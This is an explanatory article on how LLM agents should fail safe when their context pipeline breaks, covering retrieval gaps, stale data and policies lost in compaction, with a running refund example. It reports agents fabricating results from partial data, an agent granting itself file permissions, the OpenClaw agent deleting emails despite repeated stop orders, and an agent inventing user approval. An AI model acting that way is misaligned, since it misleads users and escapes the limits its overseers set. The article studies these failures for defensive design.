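# How LLM agents should fail safe when their context pipeline breaks

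## How an agent's context is put together, and how that can fail

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The model reads text and writes a request for a tool, which might look up an order, send an email or pay out money. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task is done. The model keeps no memory between calls to it, so before each one other software has to gather the instructions, data and tool descriptions for the next step. Fail-safe design for agents concerns what the agent should do when that gathering fails.

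A model's context is everything it reads in one call. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it in terms of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Only a limited number of tokens fit into one call, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls this hard limit by its common name, the context window. The same paper describes how agents use tools. The agent's software sends the model a schema for each tool, which is a machine-checkable description, usually in the JSON data format, of the tool's name and the fields a request must have. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the name and the arguments. The software then executes the request, so the model never accesses a database or a bank account directly.

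### A refund of 180 euros

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent. A customer writes that a parcel arrived broken and asks for the 180 euros back. The agent needs the order record, which shows who bought what, at what price, and whether the shop has already refunded anything. It also needs the shop's policy, meaning a rule from someone with authority on what the agent may or must not do. Here, the policy is that refunds up to 100 euros are automatic and larger ones need a manager. Finally, the agent needs the schema of the refund tool, which takes an order number, an amount in euros and a reason. With all three, the agent finds the order, sees that 180 euros is over the limit, and passes the case to a manager.

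AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes nearly the same set-up in its tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*. The refund tool has one required field, the amount in whole dollars, and a rule permits refunds under 1,000 dollars. The system allows a test call for 500 dollars and denies one for 2,000. A policy engine applies the rule at a gateway between the agent and the tool, outside the agent's code, and denies every action that no rule explicitly permits. A sample call in AWS's *policy integration* guide also includes an order number and the reason "Defective product".

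The tutorial's rule only compares the refund amount with a limit. It has no access to an order record, so it would allow a 500-dollar refund for an order that never existed. Even a strict policy engine can depend on the context the agent had when it chose the amount.

### From request to action

The software that selects, checks, shortens and orders what the model sees is the context compiler, and the finished input that it hands over is the assembled context. For the refund, the work runs roughly like this:

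1. Take the request. The compiler establishes who is asking and what kind of task this is. Jeremy Daly's *Context Engineering for Commercial Agent Systems*, a practitioner's guide, puts identity and access rights before any search, because the search filters depend on them. Without them the agent could read another customer's orders.
2. Retrieve data. Retrieval means fetching documents, records or stored memory. Daly's sample code for a support refund lists what to look for (the organisation's policy, earlier cases, the customer's history) and caps the total at 2,400 tokens.
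3. Select the policies that apply. The compiler cannot yet know which action the model will propose. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, therefore collects the rules for every action that the available tools would allow, and accepts that some will turn out to be irrelevant.
4. Attach the tool schemas, here the one for refunds.
5. Fit everything into the token budget. The space available is smaller than the context window: Santos-Grueiro subtracts the fixed overhead (standing instructions, schemas, the final request) and the room reserved for the model's answer. A window of 32,000 tokens with 9,000 of overhead and 3,000 in reserve leaves 20,000 for policies, records and past conversation. If these do not fit, the compiler leaves things out or resorts to compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a short summary.
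6. Check the result. A preflight check tests, before the model call, that everything required is there.
7. Call the model, which returns an answer or a proposed tool call.
8. Check the proposed action. Now the exact amount is known, and the policy engine can compare it with the limit.

Santos-Grueiro summarizes most of this as a = M(E(H)), where H is the full history, E is the software that assembles the context, M is the model and a is the resulting action. The history reaches the model only through E, so a refund limit that is in H but gets lost in E has no influence on the model's proposed action.

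Published systems divide the work of assembling context differently. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has one component that picks the context and another that cuts it to the token budget before the model's loop begins. *ContextPipe* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed design with five phases: Plan, Bind, Optimize, Execute and Feedback.

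The Plan stage decides what the turn should contain before the agent fetches anything. It relies mainly on context pressure, which is the tokens already in use plus a reserve for the expected response, divided by the model's input limit. With 60,000 tokens in use, a reserve of 5,000 and a limit of 100,000, the pressure is 0.65. Bind then fetches history, memory and tool schemas in parallel. Optimize orders the material and shortens it as the pressure requires. Execute sends the request to the model, and Feedback records how many tokens the call used so that the next Plan can estimate better.

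The pipeline shortens the context at fixed pressure thresholds. From 0.60 it removes tool schemas that the turn seems unlikely to need, which could include the refund tool's. (In the one run whose trace the paper prints, schema trimming began at 0.20.) From 0.75 it also clears the oldest tool results, which may include the order record. From 0.90 it also drops the oldest rounds of conversation, perhaps including the customer's first message. Sections marked as identity or constraints are exempt, which protects a refund limit stored there but not one that a manager typed into the chat an hour ago.

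Before sending, Execute checks that the request still matches the plan, including the set of protected sections. A preflight check for the refund would have to cover more, since a request can match its plan and still lack the order record. ContextPipe also describes no check on the action the model proposes, so step 8 needs a separate policy engine. Xu and colleagues tested cost and speed. On 3 of the 79 coding tasks in their chosen set, the pipeline sent about 30 percent fewer tokens than a version that never shortened anything. ContextPipe is a good example of how such software is organised, but the trial provides no evidence about whether it is safe.

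### Where the compiler comes in

Xu and colleagues compare their pipeline to the part of a database that plans how to run a query. *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025), an account of Google's open-source Agent Development Kit, compares the kit's pipeline to a compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run. The stored conversation, memory and files are the source code, and the compiler is a series of small programs, each working on the output of the one before. The model receives the compiled result, which the system throws away after the call and builds again for the next one.

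Others have since used "compiler" for somewhat different systems. In Agentic Mesh's *Minimum Viable Context*, the "context compiler" combines a language model, which drafts a plan of what to fetch, with conventional code, which carries it out. The Compiler in *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) is a call to a language model, which sorts the context into fixed fields. The model's instructions are to copy rules exactly as stated and not to "correct" those that seem unusual, which suggests that a model assembling context may otherwise alter the rules.

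The analogy fails when an input is missing, and this matters for safety. A programming-language compiler normally stops with an error if a file the program needs is missing. A context compiler does this only if someone builds in a check, because a language model will accept almost any text, including a readable context that lacks the order record.

### Failures with an error and failures without

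Each part of the refund can fail. In a retrieval failure, the order record is missing the line showing that the shop refunded the parcel yesterday, so the customer could be refunded twice. In a policy failure, compaction shortens the shop's rule to "refunds are automatic" and drops the clause about managers, so the agent proposes to pay the 180 euros by itself. In a schema failure, the payments team switches the amount field from euros to cents but the agent still uses the old description, so it sends 180 and the customer receives 1.80 euros.

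All of these are silent failures, meaning that they produce no error and later steps treat the output as good. The same parts can also fail with an error, such as when the order database times out, the policy server refuses the connection, or the refund tool rejects a call because a required field is empty. A program can react to an error by trying again, stopping or calling someone. With a silent failure, the program has nothing to react to until somebody looks for the problem, and the model may fill in missing information with a fabrication, a specific answer stated as fact that its data do not support.

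Ordinary programming habits turn visible failures into silent ones. A developer who does not want the support agent to crash catches the timeout and returns an empty list of orders, so a broken database looks the same as a customer who never bought anything. ContextPipe guards against this in one place, by logging memory as missing "rather than as an empty success" when retrieval fails. Rules can also disappear without an error. Jeremy Daly describes a system that kept running while growing conversations pushed its customers' policies out of the model's context. In a test by Santos-Grueiro, however, losing a rule did not by itself lead the model to propose anything unsafe.

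Silent failures can also affect later conversations. Suppose the agent sees only half the order record and saves a note that this customer has never had a refund. Saving the note is a write, an action that changes something outside the conversation. Next month's retrieval will fetch the note as an established fact, even if the original fault has been repaired by then.

### What "safe" means when something breaks

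Other branches of engineering have names for what a system does when part of it fails. Electronic door locks are the standard example. A forum post in Instrumentation Tools' *Safety-critical systems* explains that in a power cut, a fail-safe door unlocks and a fail-secure door locks. Fail-safe doors let people escape a fire, while fail-secure doors keep thieves out of places like storerooms.

In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, a *fail safe* system prevents damage to specified data, property or life when it fails, but the failure may still compromise security. A *fail secure* system stays secure when it fails, but the failure may still cause damage.

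For agents, it is more useful to describe what happens to the action and to keep "fail-safe" for the aim of preventing whichever harm matters most. In the comparison below, the door's badge reader has lost power and the agent's policy engine is not responding.

| Term | Meaning | The door | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Block the action when the check on it cannot be completed | Stays locked | Pays nothing |
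| Fail open | Let the action through when the check on it cannot be completed | Unlocks | Pays the 180 euros unchecked |
| Degraded mode | Work in a planned way with fewer powers while part of the system is broken | Stays locked, while a guard admits people one by one | Answers questions about the order but cannot pay |

Software can fail closed by handling a failure the same way as a refusal. STIG Viewer (2023), a site that republishes US military security requirements, gives this principle with an example: a function that checks whether a user is authorised should return "false" if it crashes. Degraded mode is closest to NIST's entry for *fail soft*, the selective shutdown of affected functions that are not essential. Usage of these terms varies. Xu and colleagues call ContextPipe "fail-open" when it cannot reload a long document that it had moved to storage and continues with a placeholder.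 Failing open in this sense lets through an incomplete context, which may or may not lead to an unchecked action.

The fail-safe door fails open, while a bank vault that is "safe" in the everyday sense fails closed, so neither setting is safe in itself. If the refund agent fails open, the shop may lose 180 euros to a fraud or pay twice. If it fails closed, a customer with a broken parcel and a fair claim goes without the money. Only the shop's own loss shows up in its accounts as a mistake, and the shop may never find out how many customers gave up waiting.

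Whether it is safe to stop also depends on how soon someone can respond. The post on Instrumentation Tools also gives the example of an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein. The pump may stop when it fails, provided it alerts the nurse, because the patient can do without the drug long enough for someone to respond. That reasoning doesn't hold if there is no alarm or no nurse on the ward. Similarly, if a refund agent stops on a Friday night, the harm depends on whether anyone at the shop learns of it before Monday.

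## Missing, stale or partial data from retrieval

Before the support agent passes on a claim for 180 euros, it has to check whether the shop has already refunded the order. Suppose the refund lookup returns an empty list. There may have been no refund, but at least five situations can produce an empty list, and each calls for a different response.

| What happened | Why the list is empty | What the agent should do |
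|---|---|---|
| No matching record | The shop has never refunded this order | Continue, and pass the case to a manager because 180 euros is over the limit |
| Access refused | The database hides refund records from the agent's account | Hand the case to someone who has access, since trying again will not help |
| Service unavailable | The database timed out, and the software replaced the error with an empty list | Wait and try again, then tell the customer about the delay |
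| Result cut short | The refund is on the second page of results, and the software fetched only the first | Fetch the rest |
| Result out of date | The agent read last night's copy, and the refund went out this morning | Read the live record |

The statement "there has been no refund" is true in the first case and unfounded in the other four. An agent that reads every empty list as "no refund" will sometimes let the shop pay twice, but one that treats every empty list as a fault will never allow a first refund, because an order has no refund records before then.

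The information needed to tell these cases apart is often lost before the data reaches the agent. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific databases that agents can query and confirmed 91 silent failures. They traced 52 to the databases' programming interfaces (APIs) and 25 to the wrappers, the code that connects an API to the agent. In their example, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent describes these as "the records". The agent in the audit generally told the user when a database was unavailable, but often did not mention that a wrapper might have cut the results short. Singh and colleagues chose databases whose documentation suggested problems, so their count does not show how common such failures are.

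### Breaking tools on purpose

Researchers study these situations with fault injection, deliberately breaking one part of a system and observing what the rest does. For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a fault-injection test environment called RetryRealistic at Carnegie Mellon University. Its agents work with a real file system, real databases and a small local web server, using eight tools for actions such as reading files, querying the databases and running commands. The 30 tasks take two to seven tool calls each. Every task has a known answer and a second way to reach it if the first fails.

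In each run the researchers made one tool fail in one of nine ways. A timeout, a network error or a locked database clears up half the time if the agent tries again. The other six faults never clear up: refused permission, a missing login, a missing file, garbled output, a failed command, and partial data. With partial data, the tool reports success but typically returns only some of the rows. (For web responses it rescales the numbers instead, which no count of rows would catch.)

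Kaynar and colleagues tested agents based on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were not the strongest models available. They used the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 only to grade the answers as correct, fabrications or honest failures. A fabrication asserted wrong or unsupported values, while an honest failure reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

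Across 2,100 runs with a fault, the share of correct answers ranged from 19 percent for the smaller Llama model to 68 percent for DeepSeek. Fabrication ranged from 6 percent for DeepSeek to 26 percent for the smaller Llama. Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model that recovers often can still fabricate answers when it fails to recover. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750. The agent had correctly added up the rows it received but wrongly claimed that they were the whole table.

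How often agents fabricated depended on the type of fault. They fabricated in 38 percent of the runs with partial data. When the operating system refused them permission to read a file, they fabricated in 15 percent and failed honestly in 78 percent. Kaynar and colleagues calculate that the type of fault explains only 6.1 percent of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model only 3.8 percent. The 38 percent figure is probably too low for data that really are incomplete, because in about 100 of the 324 partial-data runs the fault either was never triggered or changed nothing.

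Recovery is also not always desirable. The environment normally stops agents from changing file permissions. Without this block, DeepSeek's share of correct answers after a refusal rose from 10 to 82 percent, because it could give itself access. That counts as a success in the study, but a support agent that gave itself access to the shop's refund records would be breaching the shop's security.

### Silent ingestion

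To check whether agents fabricate after repeated failures, when their context is full of error messages and they are running out of steps, Kaynar and colleagues counted how often agents repeated a call that had visibly failed. The results below cover the six faults that never clear up.

| Repeats of the failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
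| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

The agents that kept retrying fabricated least. The researchers therefore propose a different mechanism, silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid when they first arrive. It doesn't retry or mention a problem, and it builds its answer on the faulty data. When the data were partial or garbled, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 28 percent of those runs ended in fabrication.

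These results do not show that retrying reduces fabrication. Partial data cause no visible failure to prompt a retry, so these runs collect in the top row and raise its fabrication rate. When access was refused, the fabrication rate stayed between 11 and 15 percent regardless of how often the agent retried.

A second experiment gives better evidence because it changed only what the broken call returned, keeping the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same. The researchers ran 27 tasks three times on each of the four models.

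| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Replacing partial data with a clear refusal cut fabrication by more than half. Honest failures hardly changed, so correct answers rose by almost as much as fabrication fell, presumably because more agents looked for the second route after being refused the first. DeepSeek's fabrication rate fell from 25 percent to zero, but the smaller Llama's fell only from 37 to 33 percent, so a clear error may not be enough for a weak model.

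Telling agents to report unavailable data and never fabricate helped less. It lowered fabrication from 17 to 14 percent overall, but with partial data the rate went from 38 to 40 percent. An agent that has not noticed a gap has no reason to apply the instruction. Written reasoning before each action seems to help agents notice gaps, since fabrication rose to 26 percent without it.

### Checking the answer afterwards

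Kaynar and colleagues also tried a Monitor, a second model that watches the agent's run. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the four agents. Once an error has appeared, the Monitor reviews every step and can send the agent advice. The final answer then goes through a cascade of checks, most of them in ordinary code:

1. The code picks out the main values that the answer asserts. If there are none, it asks the agent to restate its result and checks again.
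2. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ.
3. For other answers, the code searches the tool outputs for the asserted values and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
4. A language model checks the remaining answers for drift, meaning that the agent has answered a materially different question from the one in the task.

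When the Monitor rejects an answer, it includes a correction, and the agent may revise once, so a correct answer rejected by mistake isn't necessarily lost. An early version of the Monitor asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

With the full Monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. Without the drift check, correct answers reached 54.7 percent and fabrication fell to 13.4 percent. The improvement also includes the effect of the advice given during the run. That advice accounts for most of the extra model calls, which averaged 6.4, compared with 11 steps by the agent itself.

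On partial data, the Monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent, and without the drift check there was no improvement (40.7 percent). Its step-by-step review starts after an error, and in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs it never acted. The cascade also helps little, because recalculating from the same incomplete rows gives the same 32,000 dollars. Comparing an answer with the data cannot reveal what is missing from the data. In the shop, an agent with half an order record could write "You paid 180 euros and we have not refunded you", and the answer would pass the third check because 180 is in the record.

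### Stale values and false blanks

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a similar weakness by another method. Their software records an agent's run with working tools, then repeats the run with one tool response changed. They wrote or adapted 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults, and tested five combinations of model and agent software. Four of the faults are tool failures, such as timeouts, four are security attacks, and four are defects in data returned without an error: a stale value, two sources that contradict each other, an answer to a different question, and an empty result.

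The five agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 scenarios for each type of tool failure, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for each type of data defect. The best agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 of the 120 scenarios but only half of those with stale data. In one scenario, a user asks for the current population of India and the tool returns the 2011 census figure with its year attached. Three agents presented 1.21 billion as the current number, while the other two noticed the year and gave a figure from 2024.

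Retrying does not fix stale data. On the weakest agent, using Llama 3.3, automatic retries raised the pass rate for timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. With stale data, the pass rate went from 4 to 3, since asking again returns the same old value. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the finding as a hypothesis. It is more credible because RetryRealistic has similar results with different tasks and mostly different models.

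### What the agent could have noticed

He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SSCBench* that experiments with planted false values are often misinterpreted. If an agent repeats a planted value, the test shows that the error spread. To show that the agent relied on the value despite contrary evidence, researchers must also establish that the evidence was in its context before it first used the value, since otherwise the agent may have had no reason to doubt the value.

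One study tested agents in 1,191 faulted runs on simulated shop and airline tasks. In one fault, an airline tool reports that it has changed a booking but leaves the booking as it was. The agent could discover this by reading the booking again, but it may tell the customer first, or never look. In the main analysis, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In only 17 of those 101 had the agent already seen the real booking, and so gone against evidence it had. In another 27 it saw the real booking only after first relying on the report, and in the remaining 57 it never saw it.

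The objection weakens RetryRealistic's explanation of its results, but it doesn't affect the main figures, which concern whether the final answer was true, or the comparison of payloads, which measured how the result changed when the tool returned something else. "Silent ingestion" suggests that the agent overlooked a problem it could have noticed, but Kaynar and colleagues do not report how often their agents had seen any sign that rows were missing. Each task had a second route to the answer, but an agent that never took it saw nothing to contradict the first result. An agent given half a sales table and no row count may have had nothing to notice. The 38 percent is therefore a better measure of the danger of unmarked partial data than of agents' carelessness. In the Indian census case, the agent could have noticed the problem, because the year was in the tool's response.

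Agents may miss an error they have to infer, even when the evidence is visible. In another fault from He and colleagues, a tool moved the return date of a round trip earlier, which conflicted with the outbound flight in the same response. Agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. Prompts from the interface made some difference. When the researchers removed a cue to read the booking again, agents relied on the false report of a change in all 115 runs, up from 76.

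### Turning gaps into errors

The retriever, or the software around it, should therefore check whether data are complete and current, and report any gap as an error with a status code that names the cause. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence for status codes in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They gave agents tool results that could not answer the question and counted dishonest replies, meaning an invented value or an invented reason for withholding one. Agents gave no dishonest replies when the result carried an error status, but when the status was "ok", the rate depended on the defect and reached 45 percent for values that the tool had blacked out.

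Most of these tests used a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a question that needed one lookup. In RetryRealistic's longer tasks, agents still fabricated in 16 percent of runs after an explicit refusal, so a status code reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The two studies also seem to disagree about truncated tool results. Sethi and colleagues found 3.5 percent dishonest replies, while RetryRealistic found 38 percent fabrication. The results probably differ because Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, so it was visibly missing, while the remaining rows in RetryRealistic looked like a complete table.

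For the refund lookup, the software can detect gaps in three ways.

**Row counts.** The retriever queries the database for the number of matching records and compares it with the number it received. If it received only one of two rows, it sets the status to "cut short" and fetches the other. The count matters even when the agent needs just one record. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, a 2026 paper on ambiguous requests, points out that a lookup that returns only the first match looks the same whether there is one match or two. A customer who ordered the same lamp twice could get a refund on the wrong order.

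**Completeness markers.** Some sources cannot supply a total, but they can still mark the last page of results or the end of a document. The software should treat anything without that marker as partial.

**Freshness limits.** Each record carries the time when it was true at its source, and the shop sets a maximum age for each kind of data. A product description can be a day old, but the refund history has to be live. Recording when the software last copied the data is not enough, because a new copy of last night's summary still contains last night's data. *ChurnBench* (2026), a test of agents on changing company data, likewise attributes staleness more to a system's refresh schedule than to the age of its cache. Some services give no times. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) covers four AI search services, and only Anthropic's stated when it had fetched each page. For the other three, the researchers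 could not confidently tell a stale answer from a wrong one.

The software should act on these checks itself, because a label leaves the decision to the model. In a small experiment in *TRAP* (2026), showing an agent that a result was very old reduced wrong actions from ten in ten to six in ten. The payload experiment in RetryRealistic replaced the partial rows with a refusal and did not test partial rows with a warning attached. When a decision needs the whole record, withholding a partial record until the rest arrives is better supported than passing it on with a warning.

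Status codes work less well for document search. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) explains that a search tool returns passages whether or not any of them contains the answer, so it cannot detect its own failure. The agent therefore has to rely more on its own judgement. When Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before every answer, dishonest replies fell from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. But every tool result in their benchmark was unusable, so the experiment did not measure how often the instruction would lead an agent to reject good data.

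### When empty is the right answer

An order that the shop has never refunded is a good test of this design, because the lookup should return nothing. The instruction from Sethi and colleagues lists "an empty result" among the failures, so an agent following it might write FAILED and delay a fair claim. AgentCheck has the same bias, since agents pass its empty-result scenarios by treating the result as missing data rather than as a "no". That is sensible when the tool has lost data, but wrong when the customer has no earlier refunds.

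In the simple case, the database reports zero matches and the retriever received zero rows, so the row counts show that the result is complete. If the lookup was also live and the agent's account has permission to see refunds, we can rule out the four faulty explanations from the start. The query may still not have matched the question the agent needed to answer.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, show that this happens with commercial web services. On one service, a search for people with the seniority "vp" found 28,417 records, and the same search with "vice_president" found none. Both responses carried HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success. The researchers then gave agents ordinary tasks on such services. In the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, agents tried another value in 12 percent and never recovered the data. In 41 percent they told the user that nothing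 existed. (The authors disclose ties to the company whose platform they used for the tests.)

Li and colleagues recommend repeating the query without the filter. For the refund, the software first searches the order's transactions for the type "refund" and finds none, then asks for all transactions on the order. If the payments system files repayments under "reimbursement", yesterday's repayment now appears, which shows that the empty list was wrong. If the only transaction is the customer's original payment of 180 euros, the software has confirmed that it can find the order and read its history. It can then report "complete, no refunds, as of 14:05", and the agent can attach that statement when it passes the claim to the manager.

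## Rules that drop out of the context

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her email. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent began running commands to delete old emails in bulk. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone. None of these messages stopped it, and she had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

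Yue writes that the same approach had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. This explanation is her own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on a single press report, also attributes it to her. Sources disagree about the damage. The database describes an attempt to delete emails, while the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports that hundreds were lost. Losing the instruction would explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it carried on after Yue told it to stop.

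In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could have this effect. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and nearly the same instruction. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, their software compacted it with the prompt that OpenClaw uses and told the agent to keep going, without approving any deletion. They ran the agent to this point 20 times and continued each run five times, wording "keep going" differently each time. No run deleted any emails before compaction, but 30 of the 100 continuations did afterwards.

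The rule was still in the summary in 25 of the 100 continuations, and the agent deleted emails in two of these. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 without the rule. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted something in 13 of 100 continuations. In one case it wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and acted on it. These rates are rough because the 100 continuations share only 20 summaries. They make Yue's explanation plausible but cannot confirm it for her inbox.

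### Three ways to lose a refund limit

The shop's refund limit has to reach the model on every call, not only the first. Santos-Grueiro calls this requirement policy-carriage integrity. Every policy that applies must be present, sound and correctly bound in the assembled context just before the model acts. A policy is sound if its wording permits nothing that the original forbids. It is correctly bound if it still applies to the same person, object, action and condition.

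Suppose the shop's limit of 100 euros without a manager applies to private customers, while business customers have a limit of 500 euros. The customer with the broken parcel is a private customer.

| Failure | What the model reads | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction: the policy is gone | Nothing about refund limits | The agent pays 180 euros because it knows of no limit |
| Weakening: the policy permits more than before | "Refunds are normally automatic" | The agent pays 180 euros and considers this the rule |
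| Misbinding: the policy applies to the wrong thing | "This customer's limit is 500 euros" | The agent compares 180 with 500 and pays |

A summary can also make a policy stricter, for example "all refunds need a manager". Santos-Grueiro counts this separately, as a burden on the user, because it keeps customers waiting but doesn't let a forbidden payment through. Misbinding is probably the hardest failure to notice, because a search of the context for "limit" would still find a limit. His experiments also give weaker evidence for misbinding than for the other failures.

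### The budget for rules and data

Policies compete with everything else for space. Santos-Grueiro calls the part of the window left after the fixed overhead and the reserve for the answer the effective budget, and he measures the competition for it with a ratio:

pressure = candidate data ÷ data budget

The data budget is what remains of the effective budget after the policies have taken their share. Take a window of 128,000 tokens with 40,000 of fixed overhead and 8,000 in reserve, which makes the effective budget 80,000. The policies need 2,000, which leaves 78,000 for data. If the order records, tool results and past conversation come to 117,000 tokens, the pressure is 117,000 ÷ 78,000 = 1.5. (ContextPipe's "context pressure" is a different ratio.)

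At a pressure of 1.5, the compiler has to remove 39,000 tokens, and deleting the policies would save only 2,000. Policies are still at risk if the compiler treats them as ordinary conversation, because many compilers remove the oldest messages first and people tend to state their rules at the start.

Santos-Grueiro examined this by replaying recorded agent runs, with 1,672 model calls from customer-service tasks in AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework, and 324 from programming tasks in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. For each call, he placed a policy either in a protected system section or in an early message of the conversation, set the pressure to a chosen level, and checked whether the policy would survive. The replay only counts tokens and does not call a model. The table gives the share of calls in which a policy in the conversation survived.

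| How the framework shortens the history | Pressure 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, recent messages only | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AutoGen, start and end of the history | 43% | 26% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| AutoGen, cut at a token limit | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, older events dropped | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, older events summarised | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

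The policy always survived in the protected section, at every pressure tested. When it was in the conversation, three AutoGen settings lost it in most cases even at a pressure of 0.5, where the data took up only half of their budget. Spare room in the window therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will survive. Settings with no limit also kept the policy, but at high pressure they did so by exceeding the budget.

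Pressure in the original recordings never rose above 0.113, far below these conditions, so the replay does not show how often agents run short of space. It also placed the policies in the conversation artificially, and nobody has measured how often real applications put policies there. Yue's instruction is one example, since she gave it to the agent in a chat.

### What summaries leave out

Truncation removes text by position, but a model that writes a summary has to choose what to keep. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied this choice in coding agents on long tasks. In one benchmark, the agent receives a working program and its documentation and has to rewrite the source code from scratch. The first message contains three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and do not build on the original program. The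 summary prompt includes an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist.

On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule missing from one summary is usually missing from later ones too. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

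Scores on this benchmark stayed about the same whether the software compacted early or late, so a team that watched only the scores would not have noticed that the rules were missing. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent can recover its progress by reading its own files, but the rules exist only in the context. The cheating they observed began before the first compaction, so the missing rules do not explain it. They suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to write it into the summary.

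They also extracted 269 instructions that programmers had given a coding agent before a compaction in 44 recorded sessions. The summaries that followed kept 81 percent of them. They lost 6 percent of the requirements for what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions on how to work and 37 percent of those on what to leave alone. Summaries often lose instructions like Yue's and the shop's refund limit.

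Wang and colleagues report a much lower average survival rate of 17 percent. They mostly tested smaller open models, and they inserted a rule at the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens, some of them stitched together from separate chats. They also counted only side rules, whereas the 81 percent from Salle and colleagues includes the requirements that summaries keep best. Their figure is therefore too low for the strongest current models in ordinary sessions. But neither study found a summariser that a shop could rely on to keep its refund limit.

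Better prompts help only to a degree. OpenClaw's compaction prompt already has a heading for constraints and preferences. Wang and colleagues added to another prompt an explicit instruction to preserve every lasting rule from the user, but at most 38 percent of rules survived on the chat histories. A rule's position mattered more: with OpenClaw's prompt and one set of tool-using histories, 36 percent of rules survived from the first user message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last message before compaction. Repeating a rule late in a long session improves its chances of surviving, though few users would know when compaction is about to happen.

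### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

A missing rule causes harm only if the agent then does what the rule forbade. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measures how often this happens. Each test session states a rule, continues with harmless tasks, and ends with a request that the agent would most naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. In one scenario, the rule forbids emails to anyone outside the company, and the user asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. In another, similar to the refund case, the rule forbids purchases above 100 dollars. A program checks whether the agent's final tool call breaks the rule, and nothing is really sent or bought.

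Chen ran 1,323 of these episodes with seven models. They cover nine rules and seven conditions, some of which involve an attacker. The four that matter most here have 189 episodes each:

| What the agent had in its context | Episodes in which it broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| The full history, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the history | 30% |
| A summary, with the rule added back word for word | 0% |

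The 30 percent is an average, and the rate varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59 percent of episodes after compaction, Gemini-3.5-flash in 4 percent and GLM-5.1 in none.

Whether agents followed the rule depended on whether it survived in the summary. Chen had a language model judge the rule's survival in 405 episodes with five of the models, including episodes under attack. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where it survived, but they broke it in 38 percent of the other 315. The judges Chen compared agreed on only 62 to 83 percent of episodes, but a majority vote of three gave almost the same split.

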